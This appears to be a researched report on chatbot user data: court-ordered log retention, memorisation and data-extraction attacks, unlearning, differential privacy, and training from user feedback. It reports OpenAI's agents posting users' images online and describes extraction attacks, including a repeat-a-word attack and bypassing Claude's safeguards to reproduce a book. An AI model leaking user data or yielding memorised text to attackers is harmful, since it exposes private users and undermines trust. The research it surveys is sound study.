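A court can make a company keep chats it has promised to delete. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for training on their articles, and they wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of what it reproduced. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Willison pointed out in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order covered temporary chats and outputs that paying customers obtained through OpenAI's programming interface. People who deleted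 a chat that summer had reason to think it would be gone within about 30 days, but OpenAI had to keep a copy.

According to TechRound, an order that Wang signed on 9 October ended the duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September 2025. The dispute then turned to who could see the logs. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million de-identified chats. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she refused to reconsider in December because OpenAI had not shown that users' privacy was at risk. She considered de-identification and a protective order, which restricts how the parties may use evidence, to be enough.

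OpenAI had proposed to search for conversations involving the publishers' work and hand over only those. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected this in January 2026 and upheld Wang's orders, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang told OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text.

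In July, the publishers asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had hidden and destroyed evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). By November, both sides had asked Stein to decide without a trial whether training on copyrighted text is fair use (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*), but Stein had not yet ruled.

The re-identification research suggests that the protective order protects users, who were not parties to the case, more than removing their names does. A publisher's expert using an AI agent could probably identify some of the people in 20 million chats, and the main deterrent is the penalty for misusing evidence.

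### The images that left OpenAI's training store

Stored data can also leak. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed 53 cases in which its AI agents had posted images uploaded by ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites. *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode* (Mills, 2026) reports that the images came from OpenAI's internal training and testing systems, and that the users had not opted out of training. The links were not publicly listed. OpenAI had most of the images taken down and was still working to remove the rest. *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (The Brussels Times, 2026) notes that it was unclear whether the figure of 53 referred to images or users. OpenAI did not say whether the images showed real people.

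*OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had de-identified the images before storing them for training, so it could not link them back to accounts. De-identification would have made it hard to warn the owners, and it may not have protected them much, since a face or a living room can identify somebody whose name has been removed.

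All fifty-three cases involved people whose data OpenAI had kept for training, so the opt-out setting made a practical difference, though the number of cases is very small for a service as large as ChatGPT.

### What a trained model memorises

A model's weights may contain a second copy of a conversation, in addition to the stored log. If training makes the right next token probable enough at every step, the model can recite a text when given its beginning, which researchers call memorisation. The chance of reproducing a passage exactly is the product of the chances of all its tokens. At 90% per token, a model would reproduce a 50-token passage about once in 200 attempts, but at 99% it would succeed about 60% of the time.

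In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues generated large amounts of text with GPT-2 and checked the samples most likely to contain memorised passages. They found more than 600 such passages, including one with a person's name, address and phone number. Some had appeared in only one training document. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. ChatGPT eventually stopped repeating the word and produced other text, some of which came from its training data. With about $200 worth of queries, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages. OpenAI has since blocked this attack, but the block does not remove the passages from the model's weights.

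Later studies recovered much longer texts. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token passages at least half the time. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues bypassed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards and got it to produce nearly 96% of the same book almost word for word, but they got only 4% from GPT-4.1.

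Ordinary users rarely see a model reproduce its training text. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that, in the newspaper case, OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or about one in 830,000. By OpenAI's account, the publishers' experts also found very low rates. However, these figures count what ChatGPT reproduced for people who mostly weren't trying to extract anything, whereas the extraction studies measured what a determined attacker could get.

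A model is also much less likely to memorise a tenant's chat than Harry Potter, which is quoted all over the web, because models memorise text more readily when it occurs many times in the training data. But post-training uses far smaller datasets than pretraining and may go over them several times. In *Extracting Alignment Data in Open Models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave open models little more than the marker that opens a user's turn, and the models produced text that closely resembled their post-training examples.

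The risk that a model will memorise a chat also depends on how the company trains on it. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu et al., 2024) compared several training methods on models that complete code. A model was much less likely to memorise examples used for a reward model and reinforcement learning than examples used for supervised fine-tuning. This makes sense, because the policy receives only the reward model's score and isn't trained to imitate the original example. Direct preference optimisation, which doesn't use a reward model, carried more risk than the method that did. For the tenant, it would be safer if the company used the exchange to train a reward model than if it trained the chatbot to imitate the message.

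### Deleting the log and deleting its effect

Companies routinely carry out requests to delete stored data. OpenAI received 751,976 deletion requests in 2024 and completed 739,248 in whole or in part, according to its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026). But deleting stored data does not change a model that has already been trained on it.

This is because the weights contain no separate entry for each conversation. Training on the tenant's chat changed a very large number of weights by tiny amounts, and every later training example changed the same weights again, starting from the values the chat had left. An engineer can't subtract the chat because its effect is mixed with the effects of everything that followed. The sure way to remove it is to train the model again without it, which would be far too expensive for each request.

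Researchers have looked for cheaper methods, known as unlearning, that adjust a finished model to behave as if it had never seen certain data. So far these often hide information without removing it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied unlearning to a set of facts and then retrained the model on some of them. The model recovered 88% of its earlier accuracy on the other facts, so they must still have been in the weights.

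De-identification removes users' names but doesn't protect their ideas, and it makes it even harder to trace whose work contributed to a model. OpenAI recently announced a result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and faced questions about two researchers who had used its products. It said that nobody at the company had seen their work before publication. But it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use had helped to improve its models, according to Notebookcheck.

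### Learning without a central log

A company could avoid many of these problems by never collecting the text. Google has done this with Gboard, its phone keyboard, which suggests the next word as people type. It uses federated learning, in which the training takes place on users' devices:

1. A server sends the current model to several thousand phones that are idle, charging and connected to Wi-Fi.
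2. Each phone trains its copy for a short time on what its owner has typed.
3. The phone sends back the resulting change to the weights, and the text stays where it is.
4. The server averages the changes, applies the average to the model and starts another round.

Hard and colleagues (2018) found in *Federated Learning for Mobile Keyboard Prediction* that a Gboard model trained with federated learning predicted words slightly better than one trained on a central server, because it could learn from what people actually typed.

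Federated learning alone does not guarantee privacy. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Zhu, Liu and Han reconstructed training images and text from the kind of model updates that devices send back. The finished model could also memorise a phrase that only one person uses. Google therefore adds differential privacy, which limits how much any one person can affect the model.

This takes two further steps in each round. First, the phone or server shrinks any change that is larger than a fixed limit, so that no user can change the model too much. Then the server adds random noise to the total, large enough to hide whether a particular person took part. The noise harms the model less when more people take part. If the limit is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 7, an average over 100 phones will typically be off by 0.07 for each weight, while an average over 6,500 phones will be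 off by only about 0.001.

The formal definition compares two datasets, D and D′, which are identical except that one includes a certain person's data and the other does not. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible resulting models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Epsilon (ε) measures the possible loss of privacy, and delta (δ) is a very small allowance for cases in which the limit on that loss fails. At ε = 1, ignoring δ, including the tenant's data can make any outcome at most 2.72 times as likely. If someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the tenant's typing was in the training data, no amount of studying the model can justify their being more than 73% sure.

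Google's *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022) describes a Spanish Gboard model trained for 2,000 rounds with 6,500 devices in each. Its *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* reports that by February 2024 Google had launched more than 30 such models, with δ at one in ten billion and ε between 0.994 and 13.69. The lowest ε gives a guarantee about as strong as the one in the tenant's example, while the highest allows a factor of roughly 880,000, which in theory is almost no guarantee. Real attacks usually achieve much less than the formula allows, so even the model with the highest ε was probably harder to attack than one trained without noise.

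The loss of accuracy can be small when there are enough users. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan et al., 2018) reports a negligible loss for a similar word-prediction model trained on posts by more than 700,000 Reddit users, though training took more computation. Google found that its private Spanish model was better than the one it replaced, but the older model had also been trained with noise, so the comparison does not show how much the noise reduced accuracy. A developer with 50,000 users could spread the noise over 6,500 phones a round, but would soon have to use the same people's phones repeatedly, which weakens the privacy guarantee.

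### Why large chatbots are different

Federated learning is less useful to a chatbot company, because the largest models don't fit on a phone and the user's message has to reach the company's servers anyway to get an answer. But differential privacy doesn't depend on phones, so a company could apply the same limit and noise to training in its own data centre.

In 2025, Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with one billion weights, with differential privacy from the start, at ε = 2. Google found no sign that the model had memorised its training text. But it performed only roughly as well as ordinary models from five years earlier, a much larger loss of quality than Gboard seems to have had. The guarantee covered single passages of 1,024 tokens, so it would be weaker for a user who contributed hundreds of chats. For their main chatbots, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe filters and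 unlinking, and none of them has published an ε for training on users' conversations.

Apple can learn from private text without training on it. According to *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025), it generates many artificial emails and sends numerical representations of them to the devices of users who share analytics. Each device reports, with added noise, which artificial email is closest to its owner's real emails. From these reports, Apple can identify the most realistic artificial emails and use them to improve its features.

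A chatbot company could do something similar to find out what people ask about. Learning from their corrections this way would be harder, because differential privacy keeps what many people have in common and suppresses what only one person contributes. The model can learn to write shorter messages if thousands of tenants ask for them. But if one tax lawyer corrects an unusual mistake, the added noise should hide the correction. A company that wants it has to train on the lawyer's chat without this protection or pay somebody for the same knowledge.

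## Learning from what users say next

Suppose a museum employee pastes a table of visitor numbers for 2023 and 2024 into a chatbot and asks for a one-sentence summary. The chatbot writes that 41,000 people visited in 2023. The employee replies, "No, I meant the 2024 figures," and the chatbot answers that 46,000 people visited in 2024. The employee then asks about the café's takings. The employee never pressed a feedback button, but a developer could tell from the log what was wrong with the first answer.

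To train on this reply, an engineer has to find it among millions of ordinary messages, work out what it implies about the earlier answer, and use that to update the model's weights. A paid annotator could make the judgements involved, but in most published experiments either another model or the one being trained makes them.

### How often users give feedback, and how well models detect it

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for such replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with 25 different models. One of the researchers read 300 conversations, left out those that were offensive or not in English, and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of the remaining 223. They fell into five types, shown here with invented examples:

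| What the user does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Summarise the visitor numbers for the latest year" | 37 |
| Asks for something missing | "Does that include school groups?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and how to fix it | "No, I meant the 2024 figures" | 18 |
| Points out an error only | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Praises or thanks | "Great, thank you" | 9 |

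Estimates of how common feedback is depend on how researchers distinguish corrections from new requests. Jin and colleagues classed many follow-ups in WildChat as new requests, but still found that 83% of messages after the fifth turn were renewed attempts that included feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth turn onwards. This second sample is tiny, but both studies found that long conversations consist largely of people trying to get a better answer.

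Models are only fairly good at finding this feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave an open model, Mixtral-8x7B, descriptions of the five types and asked it to mark matching passages. It marked 134 passages, of which 58 were correct, and missed over 40% of the real cases. When the researchers left out the descriptions and just asked for signs of satisfaction, the model marked 693 passages, none of which matched the human labels. Asking for a confidence score didn't help, because the model gave nearly every passage the top score.

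Some of these errors reflect ambiguity in the messages. When a second person labelled some of the same conversations, the two annotators agreed on what counted as feedback with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. *WildFeedback* (2024), which used a GPT model to detect satisfaction and dissatisfaction, reports a kappa for dissatisfaction of 0.50 between the model and people, compared with 0.54 between people. The model therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but it caught only 48% of dissatisfied messages. A company with plenty of logs can do without half of its users' complaints, unless the detector tends to miss a particular kind, such as polite ones.

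Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran their detector on all the LMSYS conversations and extracted about 174,000 pieces of feedback, with roughly 15 complaints for every piece of praise. They then fine-tuned three models on 8,448 examples that users had praised. A human annotator compared 100 pairs of answers for each model. For the largest model, Mistral-7B, the annotator preferred the fine-tuned version 77% of the time.

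The trained model was compared with a pretrained one that had never been trained as an assistant, and most of its advantage came from training on any chats at all. When the researchers trained Mistral-7B on the same number of randomly chosen chats, GPT-4 preferred the result to the pretrained model 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the model trained on praised answers. The human annotator did not judge the model trained on random chats, so the evidence that praise added anything comes from GPT-4 and two reward models.

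### WildChat

Most of the later research uses the WildChat dataset, because companies rarely publish their own logs. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free chatbots built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to the collection and release of their conversations. Users had to consent twice but didn't need an account. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers gathered just over a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. They used automatic tools to remove names, phone numbers and similar details. A later release, described in *Worth the Wait?* (2026), extends the collection to July 2025.

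About 41% of WildChat conversations have more than one turn, and only these can contain a follow-up. English accounts for 53% of turns, Chinese for 13% and Russian for 12%. In a sample of the English conversations, 62% were about creative writing and 7% about coding. At least one of two automatic filters flagged about 10% of user messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) calls WildChat probably the best public dataset of its kind, but notes that heavy users dominate it. A method that works on WildChat might work differently on the logs of an office assistant.

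WildChat users gave no ratings, so researchers have to infer satisfaction from what people wrote or whether they continued the conversation. The answers came from OpenAI's models, which makes the data off-policy for any other model trained on it. No annotator labelled the data, but the team that collected the conversations paid for the answers users received, and had to suspend the GPT-4 service for several months in 2023 because of the cost.

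Developers can train a model on WildChat without using the feedback. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B to imitate the logged answers. GPT-4 gave the resulting model 6.35 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, compared with 6.26 for Meta's own chat version of Llama-2 7B. The fine-tuning required no new demonstrations from annotators, but the logged answers came from OpenAI's models, which had learned from paid human work.

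### Whether the content of a correction helps

Liu and colleagues tested whether training improves when it uses the content of a correction, such as the year in the museum employee's reply. They collected WildChat and LMSYS prompts whose first answer had apparently drawn a complaint, and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers in two ways. In one, it was given only the original request, so in the museum example it might have summarised either year. In the other, it was also given the failed answer and the complaint, which would have specified 2024. They then fine-tuned Vicuna and Mistral, each with 7 billion weights, on 20,000 conversations with new answers.

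GPT-4 scored the trained models on MT-Bench and on 500 questions from WildBench, a harder test made of longer requests from the same source as WildChat. These are the scores after training on WildChat prompts:

| Training answers | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
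| New answers to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave both models their best score on MT-Bench, but lowered Vicuna's score on WildBench by nearly five points and Mistral's by about twenty. With LMSYS prompts, it helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench and again lowered both models' scores on WildBench. Much of the improvement in the table came from GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, not from users.

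The researchers suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that a model trained to guess unstated wishes may stop following stated ones. In the museum example, the employee's request didn't mention a year, so training on the 2024 answer teaches the model to add a condition that the prompt lacks. This might help when a question is vague, but it could be harmful when a user has said exactly what they want. *Implicit User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, a workshop version of the study, adds that how useful feedback is depends largely on the quality of the user's first prompt.

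Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average in both datasets. On inspection, the researchers found that users tended to praise a model for complying with improper requests. Training on all praise would therefore partly train a model to comply with such requests.

The result also depended heavily on whether the reward model judging the answers was given the user's complaint. Liu and colleagues had the model compare the two kinds of new answer to LMSYS prompts. When it was given the complaint along with the original request, it scored the answer written with the complaint in view higher 48% of the time. When it was given only the request, it did so 19% of the time. This makes sense because without a complaint such as "No, I meant the 2024 figures", the model has no basis for preferring the 2024 answer.

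Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that flawed evaluation had made feedback seem useless. They had Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in good answers to 500 hard prompts, for instance by deleting the condition that stops a database command from erasing every record. The same model and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then each tried to improve the damaged answers, with and without feedback describing the error. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 42.7% to 77.9% for Qwen3-8B. With 1,000 pieces of real user feedback, the shares rose from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53%, respectively.

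The researchers then took the cases where only the answer written with feedback fixed the problem, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which of the two answers was better. For the real conversations, it chose the corrected answer in only 34% of Gemini 3 Flash's cases and 54% of Qwen's. It tended to favour improvements in style over corrections of substance. It was also less reliable on errors that a similar model had failed to fix on its own, which suggests that a model that can't find a mistake may also fail to recognise someone else's correction.

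These results are a good reason to distrust AI judges, but they also came from an AI judge, which this time saw the feedback when deciding whether each answer had fixed the problem. Human annotators agreed with it closely on the planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on the real conversations (0.24). The study also changed answers without training any models, so it doesn't show that the losses on WildBench were a measurement error. The researchers didn't have people compare answers directly because this proved too hard when the texts were long and the annotators often didn't know the subject, though the museum employee could have judged easily.

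### Treating a reply as a reward

The simplest way to turn a follow-up into a training signal is to reduce it to "good" or "bad". Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, had a model do this for its own past conversations. After each batch, they gave the model each of its answers with the user's next message, and asked it whether that message was positive, neutral or negative. They told it that words like "no" and "undo" usually signal negative feedback, and that moving on to the next stage is often positive. The idea is that a model may recognise annoyance even when it can't produce the right answer.

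In one version of the method, a positive reply earns the answer a reward *R* of 1, a neutral one 0, and a negative one −0.1. Training then moves the weights in the direction

*c* × *R* × ∇ log P(answer | conversation so far)

where ∇ log P is the change in the weights that would make the answer more likely. For rewards of zero or more, *c* is 1. For negative rewards, *c* is the answer's current probability divided by its probability when the model originally gave it. Suppose the model gave the 2023 summary with a probability of 40%, and training has since reduced this to 10%. Then *c* is 0.25, and the push against the answer has a strength of only 0.025, compared with 1 for an answer the user liked. Without this brake, the model could go on pushing down an answer that it had already almost stopped giving.

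The method doesn't use the words "2024 figures". It treats the first answer as bad and, because the employee moved on, the second as good. But the second answer came after the correction, so the model mainly learns how to respond once somebody has corrected it. To learn to choose the right year the first time, it would need other conversations in which its first answer was right.

Chen and colleagues tested the method in a game. A person and a model were shown the same ten abstract shapes, and the person had to describe three to five of them so that the model would select exactly those. The researchers used IDEFICS2, a model with 8 billion weights that can process images, and first trained it on 25 games between people. Over six rounds of play and retraining, its success rate rose from 31% to 82%, compared with 100% for pairs of people. The original model still won only 33% of games when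 retested in the last round, so the improvement did not come simply from players getting better at working with the model.

The best-performing version discarded all the negative feedback and fine-tuned the model only on answers that received a positive reply. Learning that one selection was wrong gives the model little information about which of the many others is right. For the museum, this would mean discarding the 2023 summary and keeping only the 2024 one.

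This is the clearest evidence in this line of research that follow-ups can replace labels. No annotator rated the answers used in training, no stronger model helped, and the rules of the game determined success. People checked samples of how the model interpreted feedback, but training did not use their labels. However, the players were paid crowdworkers, and the 7,230 games in the whole experiment cost $11,180, or about $1.55 each. A company with real users would not have to pay them, but without a game to determine success, it would need another way to tell whether its model had improved. The researchers also warn that their model probably got worse at everything except the game.

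### Rewriting the answer

Jin and colleagues at Meta also used what the user said in the correction. In the first of their two methods, a model reads the request, the failed answer and the user's reply, then writes a new answer. The new answer and the failed one form a preference pair for the original request. In the employee's case, the 2024 summary is the better answer and the 2023 summary the worse, so the model learns to give the 2024 summary the first time.

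The researchers also had a model summarise each user's past conversations in a short profile, which they call a persona. The employee's might say that they write annual reports and want brief, formal answers. Training uses a version of direct preference optimisation that includes this profile, and maximises

log σ(β [log(π(*y*⁺ | *x*, *p*) / π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*, *p*)) − log(π(*y*⁻ | *x*, *p*) / π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*, *p*))])

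Here *x* is the conversation up to the request, *p* the persona, *y*⁺ the rewrite and *y*⁻ the original answer. As before, π and π₀ give an answer's probability under the current model and the model before this training, and σ is the Bradley-Terry curve, which turns a difference into a probability. At the start, both ratios are 1, so σ is 50%. If training doubles the probability of the 2024 summary and halves that of the 2023 one, the difference in brackets is log 4, or about 1.39. With β at 0.1, σ rises only to about 53%, so training still pushes strongly to widen the gap.

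Their second method can learn from requests that drew no reply. The model writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model scores each one with the user's persona in view:

*y*⁺ = the answer with the highest *r*(*y* | *x*, *p*); *y*⁻ = the answer with the lowest

If the employee later asks for a summary of ticket sales and says nothing more, the reward model might give a brief, formal answer a higher score because of the persona. The correction about 2024 matters here only if the persona includes something drawn from it, such as a preference for recent figures.

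The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on WildChat. To avoid copying OpenAI's answers, they replaced them with answers from Llama, so each user's complaint now followed text that the user had never seen. They then had o3, an OpenAI model, play the part of each user and compare the trained models' answers with the original ChatGPT ones:

| Model | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Llama before training | 32.5% |
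| Trained on rewrites made without the user's reply | 46.3% |
| Trained on rewrites guided by the user's reply | 52.0% |
| Trained with a reward model that ignores personas | 47.9% |
| Trained with a reward model that uses personas | 51.3% |

Most of the improvement didn't depend on users' replies. Rewriting answers without them gained 13.8 points, and using them added another 5.7. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of instruction-following with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the replies raised the score only from 34.7% to 35.2%. This would make sense if feedback mostly reveals what a particular person wants, since the test questions don't come from the users who gave it. Training on data from 1,268 people worked better than training on a similar amount from ten.

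This method still relied on human judgement, but indirectly, through a reward model, which gets its standards from the judgements in its own training data. Before training, the researchers discarded any rewrite that the reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality pairs. Without this filtering, the rewriting method gained 2.5 points on the o3 comparison instead of 23.4, so users' replies were of little use until the reward model had sorted them. In a separate study, ten people compared answers, 50 each, and preferred the two trained models to the original Llama in 72.6% and 74.0% of cases. But they didn't compare the trained models with those trained without users' replies or personas, so only AI judges have measured what the users contributed.

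The same paper reports that feedback improved reasoning, raising average accuracy on four benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. These scores were based on an answer key, so they are more objective than a judge's preferences. However, the feedback came from simulated users, which pointed out mistakes in solutions to mathematics problems. Human annotators had already found those mistakes by labelling each step of the solutions as right or wrong.

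### Comparing probabilities before and after the reply

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to use the correction without a reward model or a rewritten answer. A model can usually fix its answer once it has read a complaint, so its own behaviour with the complaint in view can serve as the target for its behaviour without it. The researchers call this self-distillation. Applied to the museum's log, it works as follows:

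1. The model reads the request and calculates how likely it would be to write each token of the 2023 summary.
2. It reads the request again, this time with a note that the user will later say "No, I meant the 2024 figures", and recalculates the probabilities for the same tokens.
3. Training raises the probability of tokens that became more likely and lowers the probability of those that became less likely.

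The signal for token *i* of the answer is

*A*ᵢ = log [π(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *o*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎) / π(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎)]

where *x* is the conversation up to the answer, *o* is the user's reply and *y*₍<ᵢ₎ is the part of the answer before token *i*. Suppose the model gave "2023" a probability of 60% at first and 3% after reading the reply. The signal is then log(0.03 / 0.60), or about −3, which is a strong push against that token. If "visited" had a probability of 80% both times, its signal is log 1, which is zero. A thumbs-down applies to the whole sentence, but this method puts the blame on the wrong year.

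This can also be seen as moving the model's predictions without the user's reply closer to its predictions with the reply. At each point in the answer, training reduces the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) between the two. The predictions made with the reply stay fixed during each update, so the model moves towards them.

Replies unrelated to the answer should have little effect. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks for an email to a colleague and then for the product of 27 and 4. The second request barely changed the probabilities of the email's tokens, so the model would learn almost nothing from it. This method therefore has less need for a separate feedback detector than the others.

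The researchers trained four models with between 4 and 8 billion weights on about 14,000 WildChat conversations from the WildFeedback collection. Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, from 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval, which automatically checks whether answers follow instructions, and from 62.5% to 63.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on hard mathematics and coding prompts. Two versions of another model, Olmo3-7B, gained at most about one point on nearly every test.

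These gains are small, but fine-tuning Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9% to 18.9%, because many of them came from older and weaker models. The new method can learn from a bad answer because it uses the answer only as something to criticise.

Annotators played no direct part in this training, but the method still relies on their earlier work because it needs a model that can already understand complaints, an ability that owes much to post-training. The researchers found that the method worked less well on smaller models and on models with less instruction training. A GPT model also helped select the WildFeedback conversations, which make up only about 3% of WildChat. With training on a random sample of WildChat conversations instead, Qwen3-8B's gain on AlpacaEval shrank from 2.6 points to 1.4, and its score on hard mathematics and coding prompts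 fell slightly. AI judges scored AlpacaEval and the hard prompts, while IFEval and MMLU-Pro have fixed rules or answers. The researchers report no human evaluation.

The researchers also trained models to suit individual users. In one test, the larger Qwen3-8B simulated a user who liked short, casual answers. After 50 exchanges with this simulated user, Qwen3-4B beat its original version more than 85% of the time, as judged by Qwen3-8B. A simulated user states its preferences consistently and never gives up halfway, so the test shows how fast a model can learn with this method from ideal feedback.

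### Deciding how widely a correction applies

With all of these methods, a correction may be right for one person and wrong for another. Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) used a model to classify whether each piece of real feedback would apply to everyone who asked the same question, and only 48% passed. In one of their examples, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. If a chatbot learned from this that pasta recipes should be vegan, it would give the wrong answer to most people who asked for one.

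Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, try to separate the two kinds of correction before training. Their system, SLIFT, splits a reply into its smallest parts and compares each part with the original request. Let V be the set of all answers that fully satisfy the request, and V(*c*) the answers in V that also satisfy part *c* of the feedback. Each part then gets one of three labels:

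- **Fix**, if V(*c*) = V. Every valid answer must already satisfy this part, so the model made a mistake.
- **Spec**, if V(*c*) contains some of V but not all of it. The user has chosen among answers that were all acceptable.
- **Null**, if the part is unclear, contradicts the request or asks for something new.

The label for "No, I meant the 2024 figures" depends on what the employee first asked for. If they asked for the latest figures, a summary of 2023 was wrong and the correction is a Fix. If they asked only for the visitor figures, a summary of either year might have been acceptable, so the correction is a Spec. The question about the café is Null in both cases.

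SLIFT then trains two small sets of additional weights, known as adapters, and leaves the original model unchanged. One adapter, the Generalist, learns only from Fixes, using a form of self-distillation. For each token of the logged answer, training minimises

KL(*p*ᴳ ‖ *p*ᴴ) + λ KL(*p*ᴳ ‖ *p*ᴮ)

where *p*ᴳ is the Generalist's prediction, *p*ᴴ is the original model's prediction when it can see the Fix, and *p*ᴮ is its prediction when it can't. The first term teaches the correction. The second, with a strength set by λ, keeps the Generalist close to the original model in other respects.

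The other adapter, the Specialist, learns from Specs. It reads a request and the Generalist's answer, then either leaves the answer alone or suggests a change, such as using the most recent year. The Generalist then revises its answer once. The Specialist learns when a preference is likely to apply, so the preference doesn't have to be applied to everyone. These extra steps require more computation every time someone uses the model.

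Li and colleagues tested SLIFT on Qwen3-8B and Ministral3-14B, first using MemoryBench, in which another model simulates the user. SLIFT raised Qwen's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, compared with 49.6 for plain self-distillation, 48.6 for supervised fine-tuning and 47.8 for direct preference optimisation. It raised Ministral's score from 49.8 to 53.2, while the other three methods lowered it.

The team then trained on 15,000 pieces of real feedback from WildChat. Ministral gained 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval 2.0, but its score on MMLU-Pro barely changed. On held-out requests from the same source as the training data, it gained only about one point. Those answers were scored by WildReward, a reward model that other researchers had trained on signs of satisfaction in similar conversations. Users' reactions therefore shaped both the training and the test, and no person checked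 whether the new answers were better.

Knowing when to ignore feedback mattered as much as learning from it. When the researchers trained the Specialist only on cases that needed a change, Ministral's IFEval score fell from 69.7% to 57.6%, below the roughly 66% it scored before any training. The adapter apparently learned to interfere with answers that already followed the instructions.

The untrained Qwen model assigned the labels, marking 19% of the parts of real feedback as Fixes, 43% as Specs and 38% as Null. If these labels are roughly right, fewer than one part in five shows that an answer was wrong for any user, which is the kind of correction that annotators with general instructions are meant to provide. A company can learn from the Specs what particular users want, which an annotator who sees only the prompt would struggle to guess.

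Li and colleagues also measured how much worse real feedback is than simulated feedback. They had a larger Qwen model judge whether the first feedback on each task was relevant to the answer, identified a problem, and was specific and practical enough to act on. Simulated feedback met all the conditions for 97% of tasks, and real feedback for 50%. The gap hardly narrowed when they compared tasks of the same kind. A company that based its annotation budget on experiments with simulated users would therefore expect about twice as much usable feedback as its real users were likely to give.

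## Training on ratings and reactions alongside paid annotation

A heart or a thumbs-up carries less information than a written correction, but it is easier to use because no model is needed to find it in the conversation or interpret it. Meta has described two systems that used such reactions to train public chatbots. One trained a model directly to get hearts from users, while the other relied mainly on annotators' judgements and gave users' reactions a minor role.

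### Hearts as a training target

People who use Meta AI, Meta's general assistant, can press and hold a response to attach a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe training a version of Llama 3 70B to attract more hearts. They wanted a signal that was common enough to supply training data, had an obvious meaning and correlated with long-term satisfaction. They admit that the choice of a signal often begins with "vibes", but they checked the link between hearts and satisfaction, which they measured by return visits.

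The researchers counted a new user as retained if the user was active between 8 and 14 days after their first day. They estimated how first-day reactions changed the odds of retention, controlling for the number of prompts and image requests the user made that day. A ten-percentage-point rise in a user's rate of giving hearts multiplied the odds by 1.08. The same rise multiplied the odds by 1.05 for thumbs-up and by 0.93 for thumbs-down.

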